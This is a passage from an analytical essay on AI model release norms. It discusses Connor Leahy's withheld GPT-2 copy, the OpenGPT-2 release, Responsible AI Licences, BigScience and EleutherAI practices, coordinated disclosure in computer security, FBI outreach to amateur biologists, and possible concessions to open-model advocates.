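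Leahy asked only that researchers treat a delay for extra evaluation as normal, and OpenAI published the full model within nine months. Without limits, his argument would let any company stop people from copying its product by calling it dangerous. Someone who accepted his reasoning could still object to a company that never intended to publish.

### How weak the copy was

Leahy had assumed that his model matched GPT-2, because he had used at least as much hardware and had followed OpenAI's paper as closely as he could. The scores he gave in *Addendum* (2019), a short note that accompanied his decision, showed otherwise. They are perplexities, which measure how uncertain a model is about the next word. A perplexity of 20 is roughly the uncertainty of choosing among 20 equally likely words, so lower is better.

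| Test | What the model has to predict | GPT-2 | Leahy's copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText2 | Wikipedia articles | 18.67 | 43.79 |
| LAMBADA | The last word of passages from novels | 8.63 | 109.47 |
| PTB (Penn Treebank) | Newspaper articles | 36.51 | 202.29 |

Leahy thought his copy wrote worse than the smallest version OpenAI had published. He had not noticed earlier because he had let training text mix with test text and used measures whose mathematics he didn't understand. He admitted that he had "acted rashly". OpenAI helped him compare the two models accurately.

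He still saw some risk in publishing, because he thought the faults were easy to fix and that someone could save computing by starting from his weights. But he later wrote on his project's page, which the software catalogue Ecosyste.ms has copied, that he had never matched GPT-2's performance and didn't know why. He also wrote that he had published his "inferior" model after all, once OpenAI had released its own.

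### Two students who published

Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen were master's students at Brown University with no experience of language models. In August 2019 they and their colleagues announced, in *OpenGPT-2*, a full-sized copy of GPT-2 that anyone could download. Its perplexity was close to GPT-2's on most tests, so unlike Leahy's copy, it was a real substitute.

The students argued that OpenAI's delay could work only if GPT-2 was hard to copy, and that two beginners had just shown it wasn't. They also thought that publishing a large language model would help people defend themselves, because such models were the best available tool for spotting machine-written text. The computing was worth about $50,000, the same as Howard's estimate in February. Google supplied it through the programme that had helped Leahy, and the students said this did not mean Google endorsed their views.

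Their first argument was partly right. OpenAI already knew of more than five groups with copies, and Nvidia had trained a model of the same design that was more than five times as large. But the students needed a gift worth $50,000, and they built on the code for Grover, whose makers had held back their own large model. Without such help, "an overwhelming number" of people, as they put it, could not have done the same. Their second argument was weaker because detectors still often made mistakes. OpenAI was also lending the full model to four research organisations, and one of them was studying how to detect its output. Some defensive work could therefore go ahead without a public release.

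Gokaslan and Cohen had tried several times to contact the OpenAI researchers behind GPT-2 for technical details, without success. There seems to be no record that anyone asked them to withhold their model, so their case is weak evidence of whether the precedent argument would have persuaded them. They also had less reason to wait than Leahy, because OpenAI had by then released a version half the size of the full model.

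Once the other pair published, Leahy's decision not to release his copy no longer kept anything from the public, and this would have been true even if his copy had been as good as GPT-2. If six groups each have a copy and persuasion gives each an independent 90% chance of holding back, the chance that all six hold back is only 53%.

### Why Leahy changed his mind

Readers of *The Hacker Learns to Trust* disagreed about why Leahy had given way. One commenter thought it was because people had made him feel valued, but later explained that respectful treatment was necessary for his change of mind and not the whole cause. Leahy had written that he tended to assume the worst and had expected OpenAI to ignore him or turn hostile. The commenter guessed that he would have published out of spite if the same arguments had come as insults on 4chan.

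The post's author thought the arguments had mattered more. Leahy had still meant to publish after an hour with friendly people from a prestigious company, which would be odd if he mainly wanted approval from important people. He had also replied seriously to rude comments on several websites. But the order of events isn't enough to fully separate the two explanations, because the call with OpenAI may have softened him before he spoke to Shlegeris.

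The same commenter pointed out that Leahy gave up very little. His model had failed, which must have been embarrassing after 11,000 words about its importance, and an essay on responsible restraint may have been the most dignified way out. Leahy agreed that his decision was "mostly symbolic" and said he wanted to show good faith before somebody successfully copied GPT-2. But he said his failure had tempted him to publish, since most of the danger had gone.

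Leahy's account of his motives is plausible and explains why he chose an argument about precedent over one about harm, but it doesn't answer the commenter's objection. In the release condition, V was small because the model hardly worked, so a modest argument could outweigh it. Nobody knows whether the same argument would have stopped him from publishing the strongest language model available to the public. Most likely, Shlegeris's argument decided the matter, respectful treatment made Leahy willing to listen, and the model's weakness meant he gave up little by agreeing.

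Meta's notice to Heretic also led its developer to withhold models, but he mocked the company and made his project harder to suppress. Leahy thanked OpenAI and urged other researchers to be patient. The two men may have reacted differently partly because OpenAI had treated Leahy as a colleague, though they also started from different beliefs.

Shlegeris confirmed that he would not have talked to Leahy without the public announcement, though another commenter thought Leahy should have written to OpenAI privately instead of issuing a public ultimatum. Leahy had also given 25 days' notice, whereas an anonymous uploader gives none, so nobody has a chance to argue before the release.

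### From GPT-2 to ControlAI

Thirteen months after his decision, Leahy co-founded EleutherAI to rebuild GPT-3, another model that OpenAI was withholding. This doesn't flatly contradict his agreement in 2019 that researchers should take their time, since EleutherAI's first, much smaller models came out ten months after the GPT-3 paper.

Still, the group planned from the start to publish a full-sized copy, and the precedent argument should have counted against that plan as much as against copying GPT-2. Persuasion had stopped one release for as long as OpenAI kept its own model private, but it had not turned Leahy against replication.

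He later went much further in that direction. With Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour he founded Conjecture, a London start-up working on AI safety, which he ran until 2026. The founders expected their research to turn up ways of making models more capable, and wanted to be able to handle such discoveries carefully. According to ControlAI's *Connor Leahy*, he is now US Executive Director of that campaign group. ControlAI wants a worldwide ban on developing superintelligent AI, which a replicator could undo, much as Leahy once planned to undo a company's restraint. By its own count, the group has briefed more than 100 members of Congress and their staff since mid-2025 on the need for a ban and the risk of human extinction from such AI.

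A week of conversations in 2019 is not enough to explain this. Models became far stronger in the years between, and Leahy spent those years working on them. He also co-founded EleutherAI after he was persuaded, which suggests that the conversations had not settled his views. Anyone who wanted to stop the attempt to copy GPT-3 would have had to make a new case to him in 2020.

They could also have talked to Google. Its programme lent chips to Leahy, to Gokaslan and Cohen, and later to EleutherAI, so one conversation with its staff might have affected all three projects.

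## Building norms of restraint in open-source AI communities

Leahy changed his mind after a week of conversations, but nobody could repeat that effort with everyone who has a model to publish. A norm can reach more people. It is a rule that members of a group follow because they accept it and expect others to follow it too. Someone who accepts a norm may hold back a model even when nobody could trace the upload and impose a penalty.

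In the release condition, a norm can lower V if people come to think that some releases are wrong, and it can lower B if they would lose other members' respect by releasing a model. A norm also influences the whole group at once, which helps most in preventing a first release. But someone who would gladly hold back if everyone did may see no point in it once they expect someone else to publish. The belief that every model will come out anyway therefore weakens norms, though it may make threats more effective.

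### Licences that forbid certain uses

The most widespread attempt to write down norms of restraint is the Responsible AI Licence, or RAIL, which dates from 2018. Under the "open" version, anyone may use, change and share a model, except for listed purposes such as harassing people or deceiving the public. Anyone who passes the model on must include the same list. BLOOM and the image generator Stable Diffusion came out under such licences in 2022, and Meta and Google put similar restrictions in their own terms.

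McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues counted licences with behavioural use clauses on Hugging Face in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption for Responsible Licensing of AI* (2024), and again in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses* (2025).

| Date | Models under a RAIL | Share of all models with a licence |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | 209 | 1% |
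| January 2023 | 4,035 | 10% |
| January 2024 | 41,700 | 24.0% |
| 2025 | About 78,000 | 12.1% |

The last row uses a different definition, so the fall in share is uncertain, though the number of models seems to have kept rising. Much of the growth came from models that inherited their restrictions. People who altered Stable Diffusion had to keep its restrictions whether or not they agreed with them, so the count overstates how many developers chose them.

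The 2024 study also included half-hour interviews with four experienced researchers who had chosen such licences. They said they wanted to share their work but worried about what people would do with it. One said that writing a licence was "not our expertise", and another thought that users would struggle to tell one modified licence from another. McDuff and colleagues therefore designed a tool that builds a licence from standard clauses. People used it to make more than 300 licences in its first 14 months.

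These licences do not require anyone to withhold a model, and they may even encourage release. McDuff and colleagues point out that a developer without lawyers often has to choose between publishing with no restrictions and not publishing at all. A RAIL is a third option, which could persuade a worried developer to publish. That is a reasonable result for an image generator, but it would be a failure for a government trying to keep a dangerous model private.

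Many people who build on restricted models also drop the restrictions. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, traced popular models into about 136,000 software projects. When a model had a licence written for machine learning, which usually restricts use, the project kept a licence of that kind in only 0.4% of these links. The researchers treat dropped terms as violations, but a court might excuse some of them, because a program that only downloads a model by name doesn't pass on a copy. Their software could suggest a compatible licence for 86.4% of the licence conflicts in applications, which points to carelessness more than defiance.

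A missing licence doesn't prove that anyone used the model for a forbidden purpose, and nobody can easily check. McDuff and colleagues' 2025 paper calls tools for tracking compliance "severely lacking", because a scan can find code that uses a restricted model but can't show what the user does with it. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020), which proposed such licences, already conceded that an independent developer might be unable to enforce the terms against a large corporation.

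### A charter, withheld findings and tests

BigScience, the workshop that trained BLOOM, wrote down its values in an ethical charter before it had a model. The charter made each member responsible for their own work and for the project's. It committed the workshop to releasing the results openly, "taking into account the risks derived from the use of the model". The organisers aimed for consensus, and any member who disagreed with a value had a right to object.

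Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues (2022), in *BigScience*, describe how difficult it was to draft a statement of shared values. Discussions became emotional, so the drafters alternated live meetings every two weeks with written comments. Few people took part until there was a first draft to criticise. Members adopted the final text through a questionnaire, which left less room for discussion but reached people who had no time for the meetings.

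The charter covered only members, so BigScience used a Responsible AI License (RAIL) for everyone else. In the licence, BigScience states that it does not aim to impose its values on users, but some users felt that it did. On the discussion page *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, a researcher objected to a clause requiring people to disclose that a machine had written a text. He worked on hiding messages in ordinary-looking prose to get past censors, which is impossible if the text carries such a label. A BigScience member thanked him and promised to pass on his comments.

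EleutherAI has relied more on habit than on written rules. Phang and colleagues wrote in 2022 that not everything should be public, and that the group seriously considered the risks of its major releases. It could not review every remark on an open chat server as carefully, so it relied on members to share information responsibly. Leahy has since said that the group delayed some of its discoveries and never published others because it thought the information dangerous. Outsiders can't check this, since successfully withheld work leaves little trace. He also admitted that such an open community has limited ability to contain information. Conjecture, the company he founded next, decided not to publish its models by default and to ask outside safety researchers about exceptions.

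Another norm is to test a model before publishing it, while the developer can still decide against release. OpenAI did this with its gpt-oss models by deliberately retraining them for harmful uses. Volunteers can test models with the LM Evaluation Harness, a free program from EleutherAI that many groups use. But it mainly measures skill at language tasks, which is a poor guide to how much a model would help an attacker. Testing also restrains developers only if they have decided beforehand which results would stop the release.

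### How hackers came to wait for repairs

Computer security has had a similar argument for much longer. In the 1990s, people who found a flaw in a program often reported it privately, only for the company to do nothing for months. Many began publishing the details on mailing lists such as Bugtraq, where attackers could read them too, because they believed only publicity made companies act. In 2001 Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, called the practice "information anarchy".

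Part of the solution came from hackers. In 2000 one known as Rain Forest Puppy published a policy of reporting a flaw to the software's maker first and going public if the maker didn't reply within five working days. The same year CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates reports of flaws, began giving makers 45 days before it published. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' software, has allowed 90 days since it started in 2014. The practice is now called coordinated disclosure, a name Microsoft adopted in 2010 in place of "responsible disclosure", which had implied that anyone who published early was irresponsible.

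In return, companies began to credit hackers by name and pay them, and in 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for security research done in good faith. Success was also easy to measure, because a repair either came before the deadline or did not. Project Zero reported in 2019 that makers had met its deadline for about 96% of the flaws it found. That figure measures only companies' behavior, though, and some people still sell flaws secretly to governments or criminals.

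Hackers who found software flaws agreed to wait until a fixed date before publishing them, and they could still publish if the company hadn't fixed the flaw by then. Developers who withhold AI models rarely offer either. A company could announce which repairs it was waiting for and when it would reconsider releasing the model, as OpenAI partly did with GPT-2's staged release. This would work better for models with hacking abilities than for models that could help someone make biological weapons, where there may be no repair to wait for and so no obvious release date.

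### The FBI and the amateur biologists

Amateur biologists, who call their movement DIYbio, do experiments at home or in shared community laboratories. In 2009 the FBI sponsored a booth and a workshop at iGEM, an international competition in genetic engineering, and in 2010 it held a conference near San Francisco with leaders of the movement. FBI agents acknowledged that their presence might seem odd.

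Edward You, an FBI agent who worked on bioterrorism, became one of the main messengers. He appeared at a Wilson Center event with Jason Bobe, who had co-founded DIYbio.org, so the audience heard from an insider as well as an official. The FBI asked amateurs to look out for suspicious behaviour, as in a neighbourhood watch, and one agent called them the "first-line defence". According to *Becoming biohackers* (2013), the FBI helped Genspace, a community laboratory in New York, deal with the local fire and health authorities. A spokeswoman said the FBI was not investigating or watching any community laboratory.

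The DIY biology movement drafted two codes of ethics in 2011, one in May at a London meeting of delegates from five European countries and the other in July at a San Francisco meeting of North American groups. According to the Wilson Center, the movement wanted to prove that it had ethical oversight while politicians were debating whether it was a threat. The codes stressed openness, safety and peaceful purposes. Nobody has formally revised either one since, according to *Code of Ethics*, a page on a DIYbio site.

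Some laboratories had stricter rules than the codes. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* reports that BioCurious, in Silicon Valley, required everyone working in its wet laboratory to take a safety course, and that a committee could reject experiments with organisms not on an approved list. According to notes on diyhpl.us (2011), Genspace had rejected some applicants.

There is little evidence that the outreach made anyone safer. According to a transcript on diyhpl.us, the FBI handed out forms at its third conference for the movement asking what people found valuable, but such forms measure satisfaction more than safety. No laboratory had to close, but the danger may have been small to begin with. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* argues that people overstate how advanced the work in these laboratories is, and that members doing the harder experiments tend to be trained biologists. The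 best evidence of success is therefore that amateurs kept talking to the FBI and had somewhere to ask for advice.

Most people who alter AI models work alone at home, whereas members of a community laboratory share equipment and notice what others are doing. A laboratory can also control who comes in. The closest equivalents to that control for AI models are the hosting site's upload page, the maintainers of popular tools and the donors of computing time.

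### Open-source answers to calls for a slowdown

In March 2023, an open letter called for labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, and advocates of open models had to take a position on slowing AI. The next day LAION, the German group that publishes image datasets, launched a petition for a publicly funded supercomputer to train open models. LAION argued that the dominance of big technology companies threatened independence and democracy. But Emad Mostaque, whose company Stability AI had released Stable Diffusion, signed the letter, as did Leahy.

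The question became more urgent when calls to slow development returned in 2026. Research published that June by Smith and colleagues suggests where the two sides might agree. It drew on a workshop for which 75 people registered, more than half of them academics, so it is a better guide to the views of professional advocates than to those of hobbyists. The organisers asked participants to imagine the world in ten years and did not ask about a slowdown. Even so, several groups wanted smaller, more sustainable models rather than endless scaling, which is close to what supporters of a slowdown want.

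Participants disagreed about whether openness should have limits. One group's list included both "Openness is not voluntary; it is compulsory" and "Closed when necessary to protect socially marginalized communities." Some participants wanted developers to be liable for foreseeable harms, while others wanted a safe harbour that would legally protect people who publish models. Others warned against holding open models to a higher standard than closed ones, which a norm that restrained only volunteers would do.

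Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI*, support laws against misuse but oppose restricting the development of open models or holding developers liable for what users do. They make an exception for models built to encourage misuse. That exception may be the norm open-source developers would accept most easily, but it covers very few of the models that worry governments.

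### What a credible concession would look like

In the experiments in the West Bank and Gaza, a symbolic concession by the other side softened absolutists, while offers of money angered them. If some releasers react the same way, paying them to hold back would be a mistake, but offering them something that shows respect for openness might work. The workshop's proposals and the earlier arguments about access suggest several options.

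| Concession | What advocates of openness would gain | Could governments or companies take it back? |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed research access to withheld models | Researchers could examine weights | Yes, by refusing applicants |
| Release of older models | Everyone could keep and alter the weights | No |
| Safe harbour for models below the limit | Less fear of lawsuits over other people's misuse | Yes, by changing the law |
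| The same limit on companies' private models | No unequal access to the strongest models | Yes, by secretly training or using one |

Unlike the concessions in the experiments, none of these is purely symbolic. They might still avoid the backfire effect, because they offer openness, rather than money, in exchange for openness. Nobody seems to have tested this on people who release models.

Releasing older closed models is the most credible offer, since a company can't recall published weights. It would also be fairly safe while open-weight models trail closed ones by only three to seven months, because a closed model published a year after launch would add little to what people could already download. But if an agreement stopped all releases above a capability limit, closed models above that limit would have to stay closed however old they became. Governments would then have little to offer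 except models below the limit, which many releasers wouldn't see as a concession.

The fourth concession would address EleutherAI's old complaint that companies wanted to keep large models from the public but go on using them. It would also require companies to give up the most. In the experiments, the other side gave up something it held sacred, and a company that stopped using its own best model would give up something comparable. Declaring that the public has a right to understand AI would require much less of a company, and releasers might see it as the Hamas leader saw an Israeli apology, as "only a beginning".

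### Outsiders, splits and betrayal

Norms don't bind people who never joined the group, and anonymous uploaders lose no respect because nobody knows who they are. But a norm can still affect the people uploaders rely on. Donors can refuse computing time, maintainers can decline to support a model, and users can avoid its uploader. This would slow someone trying to replicate a model, who needs many helpers, but would hardly affect someone who already has the model file.

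A community can also split over a norm. Some amateur biologists had rejected the precautionary principle before the 2011 codes. *The Promissory Visions of DIYbio* quotes Meredith Patterson's 2010 *Biopunk Manifesto*, which called the principle "a paternalistic attempt to silence researchers", although Patterson also said that biopunks take responsibility for their work. In AI, licences that restrict use helped prompt the Open Source Initiative to write its own definition of open source AI, which rules out such restrictions. A norm is still worth having after a split if most of the skilled people and well-known projects keep to it. But the people who leave may become more extreme once nobody around them disagrees.

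Purists see limits on use as a betrayal of Freedom 0, the freedom to run a program for any purpose, and by the movement's own definition they are right. A norm about which models to release avoids this conflict, because Freedom 0 applies to programs people have received and doesn't oblige an author to publish everything. A developer could withhold a dangerous model and publish every other model without restrictions. That would satisfy someone who cares about software freedom, though not someone who thinks developers must publish everything.

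Pressure from outside can also discredit insiders who favour restraint. At the FBI's 2012 meeting with amateur biologists in Walnut Creek, California, agents testified that they belonged to a "new FBI". O'Reilly's *DIYbio and the “New FBI”* compares this testimony to an evangelical church. According to diyhpl.us, one attendee asked why the FBI was interested in hundreds of amateurs when tens of thousands of people were earning doctorates in biology. Members of r/LocalLLaMA could similarly ask why anyone is interested in volunteers when AI companies are doing the same work. Catherine Jefferson, who studied amateur biology for a Wellcome Trust project, warned that undue limits could turn an open community into an "underground activity", in a passage Bobe (2013) shared in *Report on Governing Amateur Biology and Codes of Ethics*.

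The amateur biologists' experience suggests a way to reduce this risk. The FBI paid for meetings and sent speakers, while the movement organised its own congresses and drafted its own codes. A government could similarly pay for tests of dangerous abilities and let open-source developers decide which results should stop a release. The developers might choose a weaker limit than the government wanted, but they would be more likely to defend a limit they had set themselves to one another.
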